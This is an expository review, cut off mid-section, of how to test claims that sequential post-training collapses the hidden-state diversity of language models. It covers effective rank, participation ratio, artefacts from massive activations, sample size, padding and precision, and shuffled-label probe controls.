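# Control Experiments for Spurious Representation Collapse in Fine-Tuned Models

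## Representation collapse and the four proposed checks

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen body of text after pretraining, the long first stage of general training that gives the model its broad command of language. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, or do better at mathematics or programming. They now often run several fine-tuning stages in a row, together called post-training. Each stage changes the model's internal activations as well as its answers, and researchers have asked whether those changes have drawbacks. One suspected drawback is representation collapse, in which the activations become less diverse, so that they concentrate in fewer directions or grow more alike. A collapsed model might perform its current tasks well but be hard to train on new ones.

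The suspicion is hard to test because a different set of test texts, a different formula, or more training of any kind can produce a number that looks like collapse. The collapse is spurious if the metric, the texts or the procedure produces that number and the model has lost no diversity. Researchers usually use control experiments to tell spurious collapse from real collapse. A control repeats the measurement without the suspected cause. If the signal still appears, that cause does not explain it.

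### Hidden states, probes and adapters

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers called activations. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension per activation, so the hidden states collected at one layer from a few thousand texts form a cloud of points. A claim of representation collapse, in the term's current sense, is a claim about the shape of this cloud.

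Papers in this literature use the word "probe" for both probe classifiers and probe corpora, which causes confusion. A probe classifier is a small model, often a single linear layer, that a researcher trains on frozen hidden states (the training doesn't change the large model) to predict a label, such as whether a film review is favourable. If the classifier does well, the hidden states probably contain the relevant information in an easily usable form. A probe corpus is the set of texts on which the researcher collects hidden states, and it needs no labels or training.

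Many developers fine-tune a model without changing most of its weights, often by using a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it, so that the layer computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling number, $B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter's contribution to that layer's output can then vary along at most eight directions, which is one reason to wonder whether adapters themselves narrow the hidden states.

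### Counting directions

Effective rank and participation ratio, the two common counts, both start from a covariance matrix. Take $n$ hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$, subtract their mean $\bar h$ from each, and form

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top .$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d\ge 0$ of this matrix give the variance of the cloud along $d$ perpendicular directions. Plain rank counts the eigenvalues above zero, so a direction with a trace of variance counts for as much as the widest one. The softer counts use each direction's share of the total variance, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$:

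$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \text{participation ratio}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) puts it in the same notation as the participation ratio and shows that the participation ratio never exceeds it. Both equal $K$ when $K$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. If one of those equal eigenvalues then shrinks without reaching zero, the participation ratio falls between $K-1$ and $K$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as "softer" than rank in this sense.

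Suppose a toy model has four-dimensional hidden states with covariance eigenvalues 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their shares of the total variance are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The entropy of these shares is about 1.04, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.83. The participation ratio is $4^2/(4+1+1)=16/6$, or 2.67, and the plain rank is 3. If fine-tuning adds variance only along the first direction, changing the eigenvalues to 4, 1, 1 and 0, the effective rank falls to 2.38 and the participation ratio to 2.00, although no direction has lost variance. The participation ratio falls further because squaring gives large directions more weight. Both measures depend on each direction's share of the total variance, so they can fall because large directions grow or because small ones shrink.

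Hidden states can also be alike in the sense that they all point the same way from the origin. This tendency is anisotropy, and its usual measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar s=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i^\top h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}.$$

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks the average cosine similarity of 2,048 held-out representations alongside their effective rank. An average cosine near 1 means that nearly all of the representations share a direction. The two measures need not change together. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state pushes the average cosine towards 1 but leaves the effective rank unchanged, because effective rank is computed after subtracting the mean, which removes the added vector.

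RankMe, another widely used count of dimensions, is computed from singular values and in its original form does not subtract the mean, so its values are not interchangeable with effective rank. Some papers, including *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, still treat the two names as synonyms. That study followed two model families, OLMo and Pythia, and found a rapid collapse during the warm-up phase of pretraining, followed by a phase in which the number of dimensions grew substantially. The count can evidently fall during ordinary, successful training.

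There is also no agreed threshold for how large a drop counts as collapse. An exactly constant representation has a covariance matrix of rank zero, but *SADL* (2026) notes that training more often ends in a concentrated spectrum, a nearly vanishing scale or worse predictions. In an exploratory audit, it flagged 13 runs whose effective rank was below half that of a healthy run at the same epoch. In its paired comparisons, it counted a drop only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, computed from 10,000 resamplings, was below the level of a reference run with the same random seed. A run can meet this second criterion without any loss of task success.

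### Older and neighbouring meanings

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) used the term differently in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. They meant a loss of general usefulness, in which fine-tuning shrinks the wide range of information in a pretrained model's hidden states to the smaller set that the immediate task needs. They decided against measuring how far the hidden states had moved, because adding a constant to all of them changes the distance but not their usefulness. Estimates of mutual information would have been closer to what they wanted, but these are notoriously unreliable in high dimensions, so they trained probe classifiers instead.

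They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on the sentiment task SST-2, froze it, and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Standard fine-tuning gave worse features for these tasks than every other method they tried, including their own method, R3F, which trains the model to keep its output steady when small random noise is added to the input, and a stricter variant, R4F. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned on SST-2 and then on three more tasks in turn, checking after each how well a linear layer could still do SST-2. The score declined under standard fine-tuning and varied much less under their own methods. A third experiment cycled through four tasks three times, and R4F again retained more than standard fine-tuning.

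The first of these experiments compares ways of fine-tuning, so it can rank them without showing how far any of them fell below the pretrained model. The experiment with a chain of tasks comes closer to showing a decline. None of the three involves counting directions.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, kept the test with linear layers and added a geometric one, so their results can be used to check whether the two ideas of collapse agree. They fine-tuned BERT-large on one of eight tasks, then trained a new linear head for each of the other twelve tasks in their set. An improved form of standard fine-tuning averaged 39.4. Their own method, which penalises changes in the hidden states, averaged 48.1 in a strict version that holds those states near their pretrained values and 47.1 in a looser version that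 allows any change a small network could undo. R3F averaged 38.5, slightly below standard fine-tuning. This casts some doubt on the earlier paper's results, though the model and many of the tasks were different.

To measure the geometry, they took the geometric mean of the largest eigenvalues of a matrix of inner products between sentence representations. They could not use all the eigenvalues because the representations typically lay in about 20 dimensions, so the mean over the full set was always zero. Over the top ten eigenvalues, standard fine-tuning scored 92, the strict version 134 and the looser version 91. The looser version's hidden states were much more useful for other tasks than those from standard fine-tuning but, by this measure, no more spread out. Over the top five, however, the looser version scored higher, at 463 against 396. The measure also mixes scale with shape, since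 doubling every hidden state multiplies it by four but leaves effective rank unchanged. Still, the two senses of collapse gave different results within a single set of experiments, and it seems unsafe to read a fall in effective rank as a loss of useful features without separate evidence.

Researchers also use "collapse" to describe post-trained models producing less varied text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) evaluates 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and finds that the loss of variety from the same post-training method depends on the data. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that the emotional arcs and openings of creative writing narrow even after training designed to preserve diversity. Both findings are about finished text, and a model could have very varied hidden states and still choose the same likely words each time.

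Research on generated text shows that a set of vectors can be tightly clustered and still vary in many directions, which matters for anyone measuring hidden states. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models converge on the same few ideas. It collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics and converted them into vectors. "Time" was the least diverse topic when measured by how close together each model's responses were, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. Most responses clustered around one idea (time is a river), and the small remaining variation was spread across many directions.

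Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the earlier work's baseline. That work had treated a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a mark of convergence and had used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. They instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs were already above 0.8. Some excess similarity remained under this stricter comparison, so the original claim kept some support, but much of the apparent effect came from the baseline. The choice of baseline could easily have the same effect on comparisons of hidden states.

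### The preprint behind the four checks

The four checks come from a May 2026 preprint on chains of post-training stages. Its hypothesis is that successive stages gradually confine hidden states to fewer directions, and that this predicts lower plasticity, meaning how well a model learns a new task within a fixed training budget. The models are small and open, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The stages include general instruction tuning, preference optimisation, safety tuning, mathematics, code and long written-out reasoning, in controlled orders. After each stage, the design calls for taking measurements on a fixed probe corpus of 12,000 texts before training the model on a held-out task, so that the later score cannot influence the metric meant to predict it.

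An appendix gives a reason to expect the effect. If a stage changes the weights only a little, each hidden state moves by a roughly linear amount, and the covariance after stage $t$ is approximately

$$\Sigma_t\approx\Sigma_{t-1}+\text{cross terms}+\frac{1}{n-1}G_t^\top G_t ,$$

where $G_t$ holds the movements with their mean removed. When several stages push along the same directions, the last term adds variance there again and again, and the participation ratio falls, much as in the step from eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, 0 to 4, 1, 1, 0. The appendix then argues that a later task which depends on a direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$ needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\sigma_v^2$. These two steps do not quite meet. Piling variance onto the large directions does not by itself take any away from the small ones, so the number of examples need not rise unless something else, such as a normalisation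 layer, rescales the whole cloud. A further argument in the same appendix does better here: gradient descent depends on the balance between large and small variances, and a lopsided cloud makes it slower.

The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| After stage | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Similarity to base model | Entropy of predictions | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | .74 | .08 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
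| General instruction tuning | .71 | .10 | .93 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | .66 | .13 | .86 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | .63 | .15 | .80 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety | .58 | .19 | .72 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | .64 | .14 | .78 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

The similarity column uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how well two sets of hidden states match. The entropy column shows how evenly the model's predictions are spread over possible next tokens. Effective rank can't be below 1, so the figures in the effective rank column must be rescaled, presumably as fractions of some maximum.

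Effective rank and the future-task score fall together over four stages, from .74 to .58 and from 71.0 to 60.7. After a "refresh" stage, one of the preprint's proposed remedies, they rise to .64 and 65.2. But this is one sequence, with safety tuning fourth, so these rows alone don't establish whether safety data are especially harmful or whether any fourth stage would have had the same effect. The design accounts for this by including a comparison stage of general instruction data with the same number of tokens, and runs that swap the order of mathematics and code.

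The preprint describes the target-domain score, which measures the skill being trained, as monotonic, but its table shows the score falling from 67.5 to 66.9. The drop matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to trust the tables over the text.

### The four checks and the three claims

The preprint lists four "falsification checks" in a single sentence: probes with shuffled labels, replay of data from random domains, "matched-token no-op adapters", and probes limited to the target domain. The word "probe" seems to mean different things in the first and last items. Shuffled-label probes are most naturally read as probe classifiers trained on scrambled labels, about which the hidden states contain no real information. Target-domain-only probes are most naturally read as a probe corpus drawn entirely from the fine-tuning domain, for example only mathematics texts after mathematics training.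 Replay means mixing data from earlier or other domains into a fine-tuning stage, and here those domains would be picked at random. A no-op adapter should make no difference to the model.

Under the stated rule for reading the results, the claim is weaker if collapse metrics predict future learning under only one construction of the probe, or if random no-op adapters produce the same signal. The rule clearly covers the adapters, although "random no-op" is a contradiction, since a random adapter does contribute to the model's output. It covers target-domain text fairly well, but it specifies no replay result that would count against the claim. The shuffled-label check is the oddest, because effective rank and anisotropy are computed without labels, so shuffling a probe classifier's labels cannot change either of them.

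The text does not define any of the four checks in detail or report results for them. Two other parts of the work resemble the checks. One is mixed-domain replay, a proposed remedy tested with a sweep over how much data to replay. The other is a figure comparing fixed, target-domain, general-domain and model-generated probe corpora. The text gives no numbers for either that would show how well it worked as an attempt to falsify the claim. The appendix describes a reproducibility package with exact commands and configuration files for every main experiment, but the package's inventory does not mention the four checks, so it is uncertain whether the code would supply the missing definitions. Evidence on how such checks behave has to come largely from studies that ran similar controls for other purposes.

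It is also unclear what "the claim" in the rule refers to, since the hypothesis contains three:

- **Claim A:** the diversity of hidden states fell, under a sound measure.
- **Claim B:** the content of the training caused the fall.
- **Claim C:** the fall makes later learning harder.

Claim A can be true while claim B is false, if any training of the same length would have narrowed the hidden states equally. Claims A and B can both be true while claim C is false. As the preprint accepts, a model that has specialised in mathematics ought to represent mathematics differently from a general assistant, and the difference might not harm it later. A correlation between effective rank and later scores does not establish claim C either, because longer training could lower both. The preprint treats its regression as only a screening test, and says the strongest evidence would come from interventions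 that reduce collapse while controlling for target performance, total tokens and adapter capacity.

The four checks cover these claims unevenly. An adapter that contributes exactly zero tests the measuring procedure, and therefore claim A. Target-domain text also bears on claim A because it shows whether a fall is general or confined to one kind of text. An adapter trained for the same amount on meaningless data would test claim B, and replay also bears on claim B because it changes the content of a stage. Shuffled labels test whether a probe classifier's score reflects the hidden states, which matters most for collapse in the 2020 sense. Only replay can address claim C, and only if someone then trains the model on a new task and compares how well it learns.

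## How a measurement can show collapse that is not there

Claim A, that the diversity of hidden states fell, is the most vulnerable of the three to measurement error. Effective rank and the participation ratio each reduce hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues to one number, which can fall sharply while the hidden states stay as diverse as before. This can happen when one direction is very large, two measurements use slightly different statistics, there are too few inputs, or the texts or software settings change between checkpoints.

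### One very large direction

Take a toy model with four-dimensional hidden states and covariance eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and raise the first eigenvalue to 97:

| Statistic | Eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 97, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rank | 4 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 1.18 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| RankMe, centred version | 4 | 2.23 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the variance | 4 | 1 |

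No direction has lost any variance, but every statistic except plain rank falls because the first direction now has 97% of the total.

Some language models resemble the right-hand column even before fine-tuning. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) audited an unmodified copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and 1,024 dimensions, using about 31,000 tokens from 256 fixed texts.

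| Hidden states | Effective rank | RankMe | Share of variance in the largest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, raw | 1.06 | 120.13 | 99.5% |
| Layer 14, normalised | 308.96 | 718.24 | 5.8% |
| Last layer, raw | 192.90 | 770.63 | 13.4% |
| Last layer, normalised | 192.19 | 765.11 | 13.1% |

This model had not been fine-tuned, yet its effective rank was 1.06 out of 1,024, which would look like total collapse if measured after fine-tuning. Normalising each token's hidden state, by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, gives all the hidden-state vectors the same length. That step alone raises the effective rank at layer 14 to 308.96.

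The cause of the false collapse is massive activations, a few enormous values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, usually including the first. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced how they arise in Llama-2-7B. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens receive an average over themselves and earlier tokens. Averaging reduces variance, so the first token is left with higher variance than the others. This activates a few "super neurons" in an early layer, which write a huge value into a handful of dimensions. Later tokens then direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, which makes it an attention sink. When Li and colleagues stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before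 it, that token became a sink too.

These values seem to be part of how a model normally works. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises earlier research, which found that they stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers, shrink in the last few, and act as fixed biases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's representation becomes highly consistent across inputs, and that removing the sink entirely makes the model worse.

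*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a first token much longer than the others must create a dominant singular value. If a fraction $f$ of tokens sit at nearly the same distant point, $M$ times as far from the origin as an ordinary token, the gap between them and the rest adds a variance of about $f(1-f)M^2$ along one direction, in units where the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1. Wang's corpus has one first token for about every 121 tokens, so first tokens alone could account for 99.5% of the variance if they were only about 156 times as long as the others. The 2025 paper finds that first-token length jumps by factors of 1,000 to 10,000, at the same layers where the entropy of the representation drops.

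The size of this distortion depends on the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the largest direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, with two Gemma models at the low end and Qwen-2.5-7B at the top. At 99.9%, the participation ratio can barely fall, so the same fault can hide a real collapse as well as produce a false one. At 70%, the ratio can't exceed about 2.0, and if that share rises to 80%, the limit drops to about 1.6. A researcher comparing the ratio at two checkpoints of such a model would mostly be measuring the size of one activation.

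*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted how many directions it took to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance at each layer. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia showed a sharp collapse in the middle layers and a recovery in the last ones, while Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 narrowed gradually. The collapse coincided with outlier values. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet Delisle and Tan found 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's variance in one direction. The results probably differ because Llama's massive activations sit mainly on a marker at the start of the text, which Li and Subramani missed by collecting hidden states only at chosen words.

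Probe classifiers could still predict grammatical features such as tense and number from the apparently collapsed layers, so that information had survived. But the compression may not be entirely harmless, since Li and Subramani also found that adding a vector to the hidden states to change such a feature worked less well in those layers.

There are three repairs:

- **Normalise each token**, as Wang does. This discards information about length, but in most current models the attention and feed-forward blocks normalise each token before using it, so the result is closer to what the next layer receives.
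- **Drop the offending tokens.** When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the largest direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) finds that the affected token is not always the first and locates it by the size of its activations.
- **Remove the largest direction and measure the rest.** Delisle and Tan used this to repair sparse autoencoders, tools that rebuild hidden states from a small number of learned directions. One of theirs explained 99.96% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained.

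The last repair will hide a real collapse onto one direction if the researcher recomputes the largest direction at each checkpoint, because removing that direction removes the collapse along with the artefact. It's safer to take the direction from the base model, remove that same direction from every checkpoint, and report the share of variance it held.

These findings also raise a question about *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the preprint that proposed the four checks. It reports the effective rank of the centred hidden states divided by the number of dimensions, so the base model's .74 means 74% of the maximum. This definition includes no per-token normalisation. One of the preprint's two main model families is Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000, so its raw middle layers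 should score close to zero. For the smaller Qwen model, Wang's comparable figures were .001 for the raw middle layer, .302 after normalisation, and .188 at the last layer. Liu and colleagues may have normalised the states without mentioning it, but .74 is far above even Wang's normalised figure. Until someone explains that gap, the fall from .74 to .58 is hard to interpret.

A low participation ratio can still accompany real damage. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a GPT-2-sized model that differed only in initialisation and data order. Five trained normally, with participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the early layers. Three failed, with ratios of 30 to 46 and clearly worse predictions, and of these, the model with the worst predictions had the lowest ratio. The failures happened in pretraining, not fine-tuning, and eight runs is a small sample, but they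 are a reason not to dismiss every low ratio as an artefact.

### The choice of statistic

Wang's table has an effective rank of 1.06 and a RankMe of 120.13 for the same hidden states. RankMe uses singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. In the toy example, the first eigenvalue is 97 times each of the others but the first singular value is less than ten times the rest, so the large direction makes up a smaller share of the total in RankMe. Wang notes that covariance-based code silently substitutes one statistic for the other. A researcher who took a baseline from one program and a fine-tuned result from another could find a hundredfold collapse that came entirely from the square root. Massive activations distort RankMe less, but normalisation still raised it from 120 to 718.

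Centring also changes the answer. For a matrix $Z$ whose $N$ rows are hidden states with mean $\bar h$,

$$\frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z=\frac{N-1}{N}\Sigma+\bar h\,\bar h^\top .$$

The last term adds a single direction, and the original form of RankMe includes it. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every hidden state, the original RankMe will usually change even though the cloud has only shifted. In Wang's unmodified model, centring made little difference at layer 14 (120 uncentred, 121 centred) but more at the last layer (771 uncentred, 823 centred). In some of Wang's later training runs, the two versions moved in opposite directions.

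Subtracting the mean is the usual way to stop a common shift from inflating anisotropy, and Liu and colleagues measure cosine similarity both with and without it for that reason. But when there are massive activations, centring can itself inflate anisotropy. Suppose that 99% of tokens have hidden states of length 1 at right angles to one another, and that the remaining 1% all have hidden states of length 1,000 in a single direction at right angles to the rest. Before centring, nearly every pair has a cosine of 0. The mean lies 10 units along the direction of the 1%, so after centring every ordinary token points almost directly the opposite way. The cosine between two ordinary tokens becomes 0.99, and the average over all pairs is about 0.95. Normalising each token before centring avoids this.

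A centred average cosine is an awkward measure even without outliers. If $n$ centred vectors all have the same length, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, however many directions they occupy, because centred vectors sum to zero. Any other value requires unequal lengths. Wang shows that the uncentred average cosine, after per-token normalisation, equals one minus the total variance divided by the number of dimensions. A rise in anisotropy is then the same finding as a fall in total variance, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

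A count that uses a threshold can drop sharply while a soft count barely changes. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and compared two checkpoints from each of three runs. The number of singular values above a ten-thousandth of the largest fell from 120 to 50, from 138 to 50 and from 105 to 45, while the participation ratio stayed between 7.0 and 8.0. They call this ratio "effective rank", which shows how unreliable the names of these statistics are. Training had removed many very weak directions and left the few strong ones almost unchanged.

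Neither statistic is wrong here. The weak directions did weaken, which could matter if a future task needs them. But the threshold is relative to the largest singular value. If that value grows tenfold, every direction between the old threshold and the new one drops out of the count without changing.

### Too few inputs, and noise

After centring, 50 points can span at most 49 directions, whatever model they came from, so a small enough sample will always look collapsed. The bias is large even in samples well above the size at which this limit applies.

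For the participation ratio the calculation is short. Take $P$ centred hidden states of equal length $r$, and write out the $P$ by $P$ table of their inner products. Apart from a constant factor, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues sum to $Pr^2$, and their squares sum to the total of all the squared entries. The $P$ entries that pair an input with itself are each $r^4$ when squared. The other $P(P-1)$ squared entries average $r^4/D$, where $D$ is the true participation ratio. So the naive estimate is roughly

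$$\frac{(Pr^2)^2}{Pr^4+P(P-1)\,r^4/D}\approx\frac{1}{1/P+1/D}.$$

Every input is perfectly aligned with itself, and in a small sample these self-pairs make up a large part of the denominator.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives a more general law that also covers experiments in which only some of the dimensions are visible, as when a neuroscientist records from a few hundred of the cells in a brain region:

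$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\text{naive value}}\right]\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\text{true value}},$$

where $P$ is the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of dimensions sampled. The law assumes that rows and columns are centred and have uniform lengths, and that $P$, $Q$ and the true value are all large. Massive activations break the assumption about lengths, which is another reason to normalise first. For a language model the researcher can see every hidden dimension, so nothing is missing on that side. This corresponds to the limit of large $Q$, and the $1/Q$ term drops out.

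If the true participation ratio is 300, a sample of 2,000 inputs gives an estimate of about 261, and a sample of 200 gives 120. Using 2,000 inputs for the base model and 200 for the fine-tuned one would therefore show a 54% fall even if the models were identical. Using 200 for both removes this false fall but also hides much of any real one. If the true value halves from 300 to 150, the estimate falls only 29%, from 120 to about 86. The preprint's probe corpus has 12,000 texts. With that many independent inputs, a true value of 300 would give an estimate of about 293, so sample size is probably not the preprint's main problem.

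The inputs need to be independent, though, and tokens from the same text are not. Wang's 31,000 tokens come from 256 texts, so the appropriate value of $P$ is likely between 256 and 31,000.

The corrected estimator in the same paper leaves out the self-pairs and averages only over products of different inputs and, where necessary, different dimensions. Because it has to estimate the mean from the same sample, the full formula combines up to four different inputs at a time and needs a sample of at least four. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but dividing one by the other brings back a small bias, which is usually negligible beside the original one. A simpler version that corrects for inputs alone is the one that suits a language model.

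The paper tests this on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the hidden state of the last token in each sentence. Because all 4,096 of the model's dimensions are observed, correcting for dimensions alone was, as expected, no better than the naive estimate, and correcting for inputs alone worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer, though it still showed the overall rise towards the middle layers and the decline after them. So even a biased estimate may rank the layers roughly correctly when every layer is measured on the same sample.

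The correction applies only to the participation ratio, because it is a ratio of sums of products. Effective rank contains a logarithm, so it can't be written that way. For effective rank, the practical approach is to use samples of equal size, repeat the measurement at several sizes, and check that the value has levelled off.

Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. Random errors add a little variance in every direction, including directions where the signal has none. Suppose a signal has variance 1 in each of 10 directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and noise adds 0.01 in every direction. The participation ratio rises from 10 to about 39, and the effective rank, which gives low-variance directions more weight, rises to about 194. If the base model's measurement contains this noise and the fine-tuned model's does not, the comparison will show a large collapse.

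In a language model, such noise could come from dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training. Researchers normally disable it for measurement, which removes the noise. Where noise is unavoidable, the same paper offers a split-half method, which runs every input twice and, inside the corrected estimator, multiplies values from the first run by values from the second. Errors that are independent between runs and average to zero then cancel. Averaging many runs would also reduce the noise, but less efficiently. The split-half method fails for errors that are correlated between runs, such as a model's rounding error, which is usually identical each time.

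### Changes in the texts and the procedure

Developers often feed a base model plain text and a fine-tuned model text in a chat template, which puts fixed markers or instructions in front of each message. This difference in format can move the massive activations. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives a small example with sentences that began with "I". Some learned features of the hidden states had seemed to respond to pronouns. Once each sentence began with "1.", the features that had fired on "I" fired on the number, because they had been responding to the first position.

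A template also adds duplicate hidden states, which make the sample larger but not more varied. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if every text opens with the same 20 tokens, those tokens have the same hidden states in every text.

Padding can distort the measurement more. Software processes texts in batches and fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of the collected hidden states are padding and all sit at one point, and that the squared distance from that point to the centre of the real tokens equals the real tokens' total variance. The separation between padding and real tokens then accounts for a third of the combined variance, all of it along one line, and a true participation ratio of 300 falls to about 9. Wang excludes padding with the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore. Any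 analysis that averages over whole batches needs to exclude padding too.

The result also depends on which token positions are measured. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the variance of the attention output in an early layer drops sharply from the first position onwards, even in sequences of random tokens. Cutting texts at 128 tokens for one checkpoint and 256 for another therefore changes the mix of positions, as does switching from all tokens to the last one. Liu and colleagues propose separate counts for prompts, early responses, late responses and written-out reasoning, because training on long reasoning might leave the prompts' hidden states unchanged but make those of the late reasoning more uniform. A single count over all tokens could miss that, or could change only because responses make up more of the sample.

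Depending on the software, "the last layer" may mean the hidden states before or after the model's final normalisation. In the software Wang used, these states have already been normalised, which probably explains why normalising them again changed the effective rank so little.

Numerical precision matters most where activations are largest. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.25 apart near 35 but 32 apart near 8,000, so smaller variation in a dimension with activations that large is lost. Wang kept the activations in bfloat16 but added up the covariance in 64-bit arithmetic, which stops further errors from building up in the sums but can't restore digits already lost to rounding. Every checkpoint should at least use the same format.

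If each checkpoint writes its own answers, the text will differ between checkpoints. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in nearly the same words each time will produce similar hidden states partly because it is processing similar text. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their main measurements by giving every checkpoint the same prompt and reference answer, a procedure called teacher forcing. They use generated text only in a secondary analysis.

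A fixed probe corpus removes this last fault and prevents differences in sample size. It also prevents changes in template, padding and truncation, but only if the researcher fixes the tokens and masks as well as the texts. Wang converts the texts to tokens once and reuses them at every measurement. Massive activations may still grow or shrink during fine-tuning and change the count, even though the text stays the same. A fixed corpus also does not determine which statistic to use or restore the part of a real fall that a small sample hides. A corpus that mixes several domains can add distortion, since the differences between domains may account for much of the variance. Errors in software settings can also remain. Repeating the whole measurement with an exact no-op adapter, which should leave every number unchanged, can catch some of them.

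## Probe classifiers trained on shuffled labels

Researchers use probe classifiers to detect collapse in the 2020 sense (a loss of useful features). However, a classifier can score well by memorising its training examples or relying on a side clue such as text length, even if the hidden states contain little information about the property being tested. Training a second classifier on shuffled labels shows what score the same procedure reaches when the labels are meaningless.

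Liu and colleagues report no results for this check. The three recent studies discussed below ran versions of it, but none compared a model before and after fine-tuning.

### The procedure

For a fine-tuned model, the check would run as follows:

1. Collect labelled texts and split them into a training set and a held-out set. Keep closely related items, such as two answers to the same question, on the same side.
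2. Run the base model on the texts with its weights frozen, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train a probe classifier on the true labels of the training set and score it on the held-out set.
4. Shuffle the training labels among the texts, train a fresh classifier with the same settings, and score it on the same held-out set. Repeat with many shuffles.
5. Do all of this again for the fine-tuned model, with the same texts, split and shuffles.

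The fine-tuned model needs its own probe classifiers. If a researcher reused the base model's classifiers, fine-tuning that only rotated the hidden states would look like a loss of information.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether a linear classifier could tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. They paired each of 500 examination questions with its correct answer and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They trained classifiers on hidden states from four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested them on the other 100.

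The score was AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is .5. The four models scored .710 to .770 with true labels, while the average with shuffled labels was .488.

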